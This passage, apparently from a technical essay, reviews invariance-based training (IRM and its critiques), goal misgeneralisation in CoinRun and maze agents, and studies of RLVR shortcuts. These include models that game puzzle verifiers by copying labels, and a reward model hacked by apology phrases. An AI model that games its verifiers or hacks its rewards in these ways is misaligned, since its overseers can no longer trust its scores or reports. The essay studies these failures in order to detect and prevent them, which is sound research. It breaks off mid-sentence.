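The guarantee holds even if the method reports no causes, so it doesn't ensure that the method finds them all. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, Peters and colleagues found that the method kept the rate of false causes at or below its 5% target, while every other method they tested had a rate of 40% or more in some systems. But it was the best at recovering exactly the right set of causes in only 23 systems, while another method, LiNGAM, was best in 54.

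For linear systems with normally distributed noise, they also prove that the method finds every direct cause, given enough data, if the environments vary in suitable ways. For example, it is enough if each variable other than the target has an environment where someone has set that variable alone to a value different from its average. A single extra environment can also be enough if it randomly rescales the noise in all variables except the target at once.

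The condition about averages matters because effects can cancel. Suppose the target is the sum of two causes and some noise, and the first cause lowers the second by as much as it directly raises the target. If both causes average zero and have noise of the same size, setting either of them to zero leaves the target's distribution unchanged. The empty set then passes, even though the target has two causes and someone has intervened on both.

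Developers may be able to get different environments without running new experiments, by splitting an existing training set on a variable that is not an effect of the correct answer. Who wrote the question would usually be a suitable variable. If they instead split the first batch of true-or-false questions by their marks, the key would be "true" for 98.8% of the true statements with ticks and 50% of those with crosses, so the method would reject C even though nothing about the key had changed.

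### Learning the features as well

With 20 candidate features, there are more than a million sets to test. For images and text, there is usually no list of candidates. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method (IRM) that learns the features from the data.

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let L_e be the average loss in environment e, where a lower loss means better predictions. The objective is

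$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for those features in every training environment. For the usual losses, this means the average correct answer for given feature values is the same in every environment where those values occur. IRM selects the most accurate predictor that satisfies the constraint. So when only the marks change, IRM would use C, while invariant causal prediction reports nothing. When the marks are equally reliable in every environment, IRM would use them too.

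The constraint is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ L_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here w is a single number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is large if scaling all the predictions up or down by the same factor would lower the loss in some environment.

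"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The model had to predict whether the digit was 5 or higher, but 25% of the labels were flipped at random, so predictions based on shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
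|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a model that used colour, the more reliable feature in both training environments. Giving extra weight to the worse environment would not have helped, because colour was still right 80% of the time there. IRM came close to the accuracy of a model trained without colour. This is good evidence that variation can reveal a shortcut that training for accuracy alone would learn, but the task has only one obvious shortcut, and its reliability is exactly what differs between the environments.

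### How many environments IRM needs

If the input is a linear mixture of d quantities and the representation keeps r dimensions of it, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough. With ten invariant features and ten that vary, that is about 12 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, though two environments were enough in the digit experiment.

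*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a simple linear model of classification. The best solution to the IRM objective uses only invariant features if and only if there are more environments than environmental features, which are features whose relation to the correct answer varies between environments. Ten environmental features therefore require at least 11 environments.

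With two environments, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can still use a combination of shortcuts. Suppose two shortcuts are numbers that tend to be positive when the answer is "true" and negative when it is "false", with the same amount of noise. The first has an average size of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the second has 2 and 1. Each shortcut's reliability changes between environments, but their sum has an average size of 3 in both, so IRM can use the sum. A third environment in which both shortcuts have an average size of 1 would show that the sum's reliability also changes, because its average size there would be 2.

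Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the constraint and have a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. If the shortcuts are strong enough, it may do so without using any invariant features. This is discouraging for language, because questions have many incidental features, such as length, format and wording. Developers would need far fewer environments if they already knew which shortcuts to worry about.

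The penalty can also fail to rule out shortcuts in nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the invariant features on inputs resembling the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model elsewhere. It is almost optimal for the penalised objective because it differs from the invariant predictor on very few training inputs. But in a distant environment where the shortcuts reverse, it can be wrong on almost all inputs. A language model could similarly do the arithmetic on anything that looks like a training question and read the mark on everything else. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not whether training would find one.

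### Problems with the practical version

The penalty also allows solutions that the original constraint excludes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows such a failure with only two features. The answer and both features are each either +1 or −1. The intended feature matches the answer 90% of the time, while the shortcut matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other.

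The predictor has two numbers to learn. It outputs a in the direction of both features when they agree, and b in the direction of the intended feature when they disagree. With a squared loss, the penalty is zero if

$$0.74a^2 + 0.26b^2 = 0.70a + 0.10b,$$

$$0.70a^2 + 0.30b^2 = 0.65a + 0.15b.$$

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores the shortcut. Another is a ≈ 0.956 and b ≈ 0.294, which uses it. The second has the lower training loss, so the penalised method selects it when λ is large. Kamath and colleagues then tested an environment in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The penalised method, which was designed to remove the shortcut, had a loss of 0.38 there, higher than both ordinary training (0.28) and the predictor that ignores the shortcut (0.18).

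Adding environments that differ only in the shortcut's reliability would not remove this solution, because their equations are combinations of the two above. The original constraint does exclude it. When the features disagree, the intended one is right 69% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, so a classifier that could do more than rescale the output would need to treat the environments differently.

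Kamath and colleagues also point out that in a finite sample, even a truly invariant predictor looks slightly variable. They cite experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both co-wrote the IRM paper, in which ordinary training with modern networks and data augmentation matched the best methods for generalising to new environments. They also cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who argue that IRM has an advantage only when the inputs in different environments overlap substantially.

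Later work examined when invariance helps and tried to improve the objective. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compared the two methods on versions of the coloured digits in which the misleading colours had different causes. In one version, the link between colour and label comes from which images are included, but the distribution of the label given the whole image is the same in every environment. The best prediction is therefore also the same, so an ordinary learner with enough data and capacity doesn't have to trade accuracy in one environment for accuracy in another.

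*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tested a "reciprocal" objective called MRI. On one version of the coloured digits, its test loss was 0.29 with the better of two optimisation methods, compared with 0.47 for IRM, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal model. With the other method, IRM's loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as that of a perfectly invariant but useless model that gives every label a probability of 50%. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) showed that the IRM penalty measures how much the loss varies as the classifier changes. It proposed a different measure of variation that performed competitively on several benchmarks.

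These results show that a penalty on a flexible network is a much weaker test than checking each set of known features. They do not undermine the idea that a cause should predict in the same way across environments.

### From prediction to reinforcement learning

RLVR averages the reward over all the training questions, regardless of environment, so it has the same weakness as ordinary training on the coloured digits. Many verifiable tasks are more favourable to sound reasoning, however. A quarter of the digit labels were wrong, whereas a good mathematics answer key contains few mistakes, so sound reasoning can earn full reward in every environment and a shortcut that sometimes fails will earn less. Arjovsky and colleagues note that ordinary training can find an invariant rule when perfect prediction is possible, though it may need data from many environments.

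The difficulty returns if the model cannot yet solve the problems reliably. If it gets 75% of them right by working them out and 85% by using a shortcut, the reward favours the shortcut, just as ordinary training favoured colour. As the model improves, working the problems out can become the more accurate method, but by then the model may have almost stopped trying it.

This is one way a policy affects its own data. In single-question RLVR the effect is limited, because the developer chooses the questions and already has the answer key. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can check before training how often its answers match the key in each source of questions.

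In tasks with many steps, the policy also influences the observations it receives next. Suppose a robot always takes the same route and passes a blue door just before turning right to reach its goal. In its data, turning right after a blue door always leads to success, although the door has nothing to do with where the goal is. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu et al., 2025) describes how narrow exploration can reinforce misleading correlations of this kind. Starting the robot in different places would break the correlation, but more runs along the usual route would not.

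CausalPPO, one of the algorithms they introduce, eliminated at least 99.8% of the gap that misleading features caused in a simulated control task. But it is built to ignore those features, so the result shows the benefit of knowing which features to ignore, not how to find them.

Applying invariance to reinforcement learning should mean requiring the relation between the intended feature and the correct answer to stay the same across environments. Average reward can still differ, because one environment may contain harder questions. A model that always does the arithmetic might get 95% of two-digit products right and 60% of four-digit ones while using the same feature for both.

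Penalising differences in reward can even make a model worse. Suppose the success rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and a developer maximises their average minus λ times their variance:

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} - \lambda\,\frac{(r_1 - r_2)^2}{4}.$$

If λ is greater than about 3.3, lowering the rate of 0.9 slightly improves this objective. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identified this problem in training models to respond consistently to the same request in different wordings. A program could check the answers to some versions of a request, such as multiple-choice questions, while other versions relied on a less trustworthy judge. An ordinary penalty could close the gap by making the model worse on the reliable versions.

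The proposed solution, AIR, treats the average result on the checkable versions as a fixed target and adjusts only the open-ended versions towards it. Accuracy across groups of related prompts rose by 12.71%, and consistency on unfamiliar prompts by 33.49%. But AIR still compares levels of reward. If a model scores higher on an open-ended version than on the checkable one, AIR treats the difference as a sign of reward hacking and pushes the score down. That is reasonable when the judge is easy to fool, but it would also penalise a model for being better at open-ended questions.

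### An identifiability theorem for reward models

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in reward models, which may learn to favour long or flattering responses because people happened to prefer them in the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, variation across environments can identify the features that really determine the reward.

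In their setting, C now stands for everything about a question and response that affects the true reward, and S for everything irrelevant to it. The network sees a mixture o = g(C, S) from which both could in principle be recovered. The environments change only how S behaves, and the reward depends on C in the same way everywhere. The theorem makes three further assumptions about the environments and the features φ(o) that the network learns:

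- Any set of combinations of C and S that we cannot define by C alone has a different probability in at least two environments.
- The learned features have the same distribution in every environment.
- C contains everything needed to predict the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned features are also enough to predict it.

The learned features must equal C up to an invertible transformation, meaning that each can be calculated from the other. If the features depended on S, some range of their values would correspond to a set that C alone could not define. The probability of that set would then differ between environments, which contradicts the second assumption. So the features depend only on C. They also cannot merge different values of C, because that would give a shorter summary that still predicted the reward, and C is already as short as possible.

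The first assumption can hold for irrelevant features with only a few values, such as a tick or a cross, but it cannot hold for a continuous one with any finite number of environments. Suppose S is the length of a response on a scale from 0 to 1. In one environment all lengths are equally common, and in another their density is 2s, so longer responses are more common. Lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 make up exactly half of the responses in both, so a feature that recorded whether the length was in this range would pass the invariance test. A third environment might rule out this feature, but a theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov implies that some other set of lengths would have the same probability in all three, and the same is true for any finite number of environments.

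The second assumption also rules out useful kinds of variation. Because the learned features are equivalent to C, it requires C to have the same distribution in every environment. In the true-or-false example, invariant causal prediction could identify C only when the share of true statements changed, which the assumption forbids. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned against matching feature distributions across environments, because the distribution of a true cause can change too.

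Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model, CausalRM, which divides a network's internal representation into two parts. It predicts the reward from one part and trains the other to contain as little information about the reward as possible. The training objective does not use environment labels or enforce the second assumption, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover CausalRM. Yang and colleagues suggest using controlled changes across several environments in future work.

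Their experiments provide direct evidence about what the reward model depends on. They changed only the final answer in mathematics solutions and checked whether the score moved in the right direction.

| Reward model | Score fell when a correct answer became wrong | Score rose when a wrong answer became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

CausalRM clearly depended more on the final answer, but a program that checks the answer against a correct key would respond correctly to every such change. Even a reward model that identified C perfectly would give the computing and justifying policies the same score, because they write the same text.

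## Experiments that changed the tasks, the rules or the verifier

In the true-or-false example, changing the ticks and crosses in one batch of questions made an ordinary outcome reward favour arithmetic. In real experiments, researchers have similarly changed the tasks, the rules or the verifier, then checked which strategy a model had learned. The best-known of these experiments predates RLVR and uses a video game.

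### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right end. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent usually carried on past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

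Going to the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Going right earned almost as much reward in training as seeking the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* training, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random. This doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the coin, because many coins lie on the way, and a policy that just moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50% of those levels. An agent that always goes right therefore misses about 41% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels have a randomly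 placed coin, that agent gives up less than 1% of the available reward.

In the original training levels, aiming for the wall would have earned the same reward as aiming for the coin or going right. To separate going right from aiming for the wall, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. But the network's critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the policy, gave its highest predictions just before the wall. The same reward had taught the policy to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall, both as substitutes for the coin.

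The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as an example of goal misgeneralisation, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the main test, but the test with the passable wall suggests that the agent had instead learned to go right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Training in mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, kept using location as a guide until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

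Armstrong and colleagues identified the intended goal without any reward from the new levels. Their agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. A proprietary algorithm called ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and could show a person an image typical of each. One choice between the two images settled which function was right. After more training on the chosen function, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both candidates without the person's choice. A single bit of information was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two.

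### How rare the informative tasks can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many training levels need to separate the right goal from the wrong one. They call a level distinguishing if an ideal policy for the wrong goal can do badly on the right one. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training succeeds if it gets within ε of the best possible average reward. They prove that if α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level can count as successful. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the allowed ε.

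The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, not that it will. In the experiments, a mouse moved around simple mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training led the mouse to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. These results and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that no single share is safe for every task.

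Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so replaying high-regret levels gives it more practice on levels that distinguish the goals. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edited levels. One version of it, which was given the exact maximum reward for each level, worked at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%.

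On the keys-and-chests task, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best reward from experience. If no training level is distinguishing, the method has nothing to replay, so it works only if its edits can create distinguishing levels.

Regret is easier to calculate in RLVR. If a question has a checkable right answer, the best possible reward is 1, and the regret is 1 minus the pass rate. But high regret could mean either that a shortcut has failed or that the question is hard. Replaying high-regret questions would give the model more practice on both kinds.

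### Which tied strategy training selects

When two strategies earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the network and how it learns. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest of the features that earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expected substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, because such goals rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

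Their own keys-and-chests experiment fits the second reason. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

It is harder to predict which feature is simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour,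 with a cross the most influential feature and black the least. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so we can't conclude that either colour or shape is generally simpler for such networks.

Agents that learned to reach one object and then another kept some of their preference for the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order could significantly change the final preferences. So even if two training runs end with the same task and reward, an earlier stage can determine which of the tied features the agent follows.

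The preferences were nevertheless quite regular. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Behaviour can therefore be predictable even when the reward does not determine it.

A test can reveal a shortcut only if it changes something the shortcut depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested game-playing agents on simplified versions of their games. Changing colours had little effect on agents that received a symbolic description of the objects, but these agents failed after most changes to the gameplay. In Pong, an agent can appear to track the ball when it is relying on the opponent's behaviour. Changing how the opponent moves might reveal this, but repainting the ball would not.

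### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Changing the verifier can have the same effect as changing the tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and whether each train is eastbound or westbound, and the model has to find a rule that explains the difference. For example, if train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound, a good answer would be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

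A simple verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and checks whether it predicts every label correctly. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. The answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes, although it only copies the label and is useless for any other train.

Their solution is to also check the answer on a copy of the puzzle with different names. In the copy, train0 might become t1 and its car c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, while the statement about train0 fails because the copy has no train0. They call this isomorphic verification because the two puzzles have the same logical structure. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

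They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts for the models that produced any, and for GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
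| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on medium or hard puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of all shortcuts, so the overall trend depends heavily on one model. On the hard puzzles, only 3% of its answers were rules that passed both checks, and another 74% were shortcuts. The simple verifier would therefore score it at about 77%, well above GPT-5, which solved 50% of the hard puzzles with almost no shortcuts.

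With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found more real solutions. Its accuracy on hard puzzles under the stricter check rose from 8% at low effort to 23% at medium and 44% at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding ways around the verifier. The counts fit that explanation, but also fit one in which the model keeps trying to find a rule and falls back on a list when it fails.

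Some answers put the list in the form of a rule. GPT-5 once answered that a train was eastbound if it had one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues worry that optimisation may encourage models to conceal shortcuts. That is possible, but GPT-5 may have written a rule only because the task required one.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. This comparison is weak on its own because the model families differ in many ways and the training methods listed for OpenAI's models are presumed. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. A closer comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which produced none, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which produced 13 after a longer period of RLVR, but 13 out of 1,000 is a small number.

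The training experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the stricter verifier, and kept everything else the same. They scored the answers from both runs with both verifiers, with a maximum reward of 10.

In the run with the simple verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. With only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, we can't say how often this would happen or how large the gap would usually be. But the sudden divergence in only one of the runs is strong evidence that the simple verifier caused the shortcuts.

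The stricter verifier still checks only the model's final answer, so its reward is an outcome reward. It can distinguish lists from general rules because they are different answers, but it would still give the computing and justifying policies the same reward.

Renaming also fails to distinguish some wrong rules from the right one. Suppose every eastbound train has a red car and three cars in total, while no westbound train has either feature. A rule about colour and a rule about the number of cars would both pass both checks. So would a long list that identified each eastbound train by its features instead of its name. Testing the rule on new trains would separate these answers, and a reward based on that test would also depend only on the output.

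### Changing the rules of arithmetic

A model can also get answers right by recalling a rule that usually holds, without using the rule in the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) on 472 problems from MATH. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each problem with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 rather than 14. A model that always uses the normal order would get the original question right and the changed one wrong.

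They compared models trained with outcome supervision and models trained with process supervision.

| Model | Supervision | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01% | 38.14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.92% | 58.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24% | 43.64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.06% | 73.35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44% | 22.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.80% | 36.78% |

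The two kinds of supervision gave almost the same accuracy under normal rules but very different results under changed ones. Some outcome-trained models restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the usual order.

This difference may not come from the type of supervision alone. Chen and colleagues do not say what data they used to train either set of models. If the process-supervised models saw more problems with unusual rules, or more demonstrations of following instructions, that could explain some or all of the gap. The paper also does not report how the models scored before this training. Pretraining data contains a lot of ordinary arithmetic, so outcome supervision may have preserved an existing habit rather than created one.

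Chen and colleagues also note that the drop under outcome supervision was larger for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 3-billion one, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the larger model started from a higher accuracy, and the two drops were almost the same in proportion. The larger model's score under changed rules was 55% of its normal score, compared with 56% for the smaller model.

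### What the screening theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues explain the results with a theorem about screening off. As before, C is the intended feature and S is the shortcut. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- In the training data, once we know S, C tells us nothing more about the reward.
- S is much easier to learn than C, meaning that a network needs far fewer examples to learn it.

They conclude that training favours an internal representation Z that depends only on S, for which

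$$I(Z; C \mid S) = 0.$$

In words, Z contains no information about C beyond what S already provides. This is true of anything calculated from S alone, however the network was trained. The important claim is that training will favour such a representation. The proof bases this on the second assumption and the idea that training prefers easier features when the rewards are similar, so the theorem states simplicity bias precisely but doesn't derive it.

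The second assumption matters most when S and C would earn the same reward. If the shortcut predicts the answer key better than sound reasoning does, the reward favours the shortcut even if it is harder to learn. When the rewards are equal, the assumption is plausible for many shortcuts, though Brown and Young's results show that it can be hard to tell which feature is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues accept that their conclusions weaken when the shortcut is difficult or the intended reasoning is simple.

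A second theorem concerns the amount of data. Let η be the share of question types on which the shortcut agrees with the right reasoning, and let δ be a lower bound on the average loss on the others. The expected loss on a broad test is then at least

$$(1-\eta)\,\delta.$$

If the shortcut works on 70% of question types and the loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the overall loss is at least 0.15, whether the model trained on a thousand questions or a million. But the proof assumes that the model is still using the shortcut. It supports the conclusion that more questions of the same kind won't help, but does not show how many questions of a new kind would make a model stop using the shortcut. The mouse experiments are more informative about that.

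According to their third theorem, process rewards exclude shortcuts. This depends on the assumption that a model using a shortcut cannot produce valid intermediate steps. The justifying policy is a counterexample because it uses a shortcut and still writes valid steps.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the two features inside the networks. They used questions in which a familiar symbol had a new meaning, such as a plus sign that meant multiplication, and trained linear probes to predict either the symbol or the operation it stood for. In the outcome-trained models, the probes predicted the symbol from the first layer, but did not predict the operation much better than chance at any layer. In the process-trained models, probe accuracy for the operation rose in layers 16 to 24.

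These results come from a single run for each model. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. That may well have happened here, because the outcome-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.64% of the changed problems, which it could hardly have done without representing the new rules somehow. The probe results suggest that process supervision made the operation easier to read from the network, but not that outcome supervision removed it.

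### Anchoring some versions of a question to others

Developers can also vary the wording or format of a request while keeping its meaning the same. Wang and colleagues designed AIR (Anchor Invariance Regularization) for this setting, to bring scores on open-ended versions closer to scores on checkable ones. An ordinary penalty on the squared difference between two scores pushes the better one down as hard as it pushes the worse one up. AIR treats the checkable score, called the anchor, as a constant when it calculates the penalty's effect, so the penalty acts directly only on the open-ended score. An update could still affect the anchor indirectly because the same network answers both versions.

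Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The checkable versions used formats such as multiple choice. The open-ended versions of the harmful requests used common jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often a model got every version of a request right when the prompts were produced differently from those in training.

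| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.73% | 14.71% | 40.71% |
| GRPO with an ordinary penalty | 8.82% | 3.68% | 42.48% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.78% | 47.79% | 61.06% |

The ordinary penalty made the first two results worse, while AIR improved all three. With GSPO, a related training algorithm, AIR again produced large gains in safety and moral reasoning, but the mathematics score fell from 54.87% to 51.33%. AIR helps less in mathematics because most of the open-ended answers can also be checked.

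In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended safety requests with a program that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". The models learned to earn this reward with or without AIR. According to a stricter judge, the model trained with AIR had largely learned to respond safely, but the one trained without it had not. The checkable versions evidently supplied information that the faulty reward lacked.

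AIR can distinguish a model that responds to a request's meaning from one that responds to its wording, as long as the wording varies. If every version of a harmful request contained the same telltale word, a model that responded only to that word could still be perfectly consistent.

### Adding noise to the reasoning

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the network's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step during training. Their method, a form of counterfactual policy optimisation called GC²PO, gives the step a higher reward if the probabilities of the possible answers stay about the same. To discourage steps that are stable only because they contain nothing useful, it gives a second reward for keeping the hidden state large after the noise.

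Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.6% accuracy before further training, 69.6% after GRPO and 71.8% after GC²PO. The paper also claims that the best policy under the new reward identifies the true causal variables, but the reward it actually uses doesn't support that claim.

The noise has the same strength in every direction, so it disturbs the causal features and the shortcuts alike. The second reward also fails to do its job. If u has d dimensions, the noise in each has a standard deviation of α‖u‖/√d, where α is a fixed constant, and the expected squared size of the noisy state is

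$$\|u\|^2 + d\left(\frac{\alpha\|u\|}{\sqrt d}\right)^2 = (1+\alpha^2)\,\|u\|^2.$$

Dividing by the original squared size gives 1 + α² for every step, whether or not the step is useful. A model could earn the remaining reward, for stability, by becoming certain of its answer early, so the justifying policy might do very well. GC²PO may be useful for training models, but its higher accuracy is not evidence that it selects causal reasoning.

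### What each change can identify

Chen and colleagues describe the changed rules only as a test, so the table row for that change shows which reasoning processes it could distinguish if a developer used it in training.

| Change | Does the added signal use the reasoning? | Strategies it can separate | Strategies it leaves tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin in some levels | No | Going to the coin and going right | Different ways of finding the coin |
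| Replay levels with high regret | No | Goals that differ only on rare levels | Goals that agree on every available level |
| Check answers on a renamed copy | No | General rules and lists of names | Different rules that fit the same examples |
| Change the rules of arithmetic in some questions | No | Using the stated rule and recalling the usual one | The computing and justifying policies |
| Reward valid written steps | Yes | Valid and invalid working | The computing and justifying policies |
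| Anchor open-ended versions to checkable ones | No | Responding to meaning and to wording | Meaning and any cue present in every version |
| Reward answers that survive noise in hidden states | Yes | Stable and unstable answers | Sound reasoning and a confident shortcut |

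## What good performance under every intervention would reveal

Moving the coin or renaming the trains distinguishes some strategies but not others. Suppose a developer could confirm that a model made good decisions after every change to its environment, including changes to variables the model never sees. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, we could then work out a causal model of the environment from those decisions. This causal model would describe how the environment works but leave open how the agent reaches its decisions.

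### Causal influence diagrams and local interventions

Richens and Everitt describe an agent's task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are the variables that make up the environment. The decision node is what the agent chooses, and the arrows into it show what information the agent has. The utility node is a number calculated from the variables with arrows into it, and it serves as a reward.

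Suppose a doctor must give a painkiller to everyone on a ward or to no one. Infection (X) makes pain (Y) more likely. The painkiller is worth 4 points to a patient in pain and, because of side effects, −1 to a patient without pain. Withholding it is worth 0. With D for the decision and U for the utility, the diagram is X → Y → U ← D.

A local intervention applies a fixed function f to a variable's value and ignores all the other variables. Curing every infection is local, and so is raising every patient's temperature by one degree. The new probability of a value v is the total probability of the values that f turns into v:

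$$P(v \mid \text{pa}; \sigma) = \sum_{v' : f(v') = v} P(v' \mid \text{pa}),$$

where σ is the intervention and pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes. Curing only the patients in pain would not be local, because infection would then depend on pain. Pain already depends on infection, so the graph would contain a loop. An observer who doesn't yet know the graph can't tell which interventions create loops, but local ones never do.

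A mixture of interventions applies one intervention chosen at random from several, for example the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q.

### Reading a probability from a change of decision

Suppose we don't know how often infected patients are in pain, but we can ask the doctor what to do under different mixtures of interventions. The doctor knows which mixture applies and always makes the best decision. Let p be the probability that a patient is in pain when everyone is infected. The painkiller is then worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 on average.

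A second intervention removes all pain, so the painkiller is worth −1. If the first intervention happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise, the painkiller's average value is

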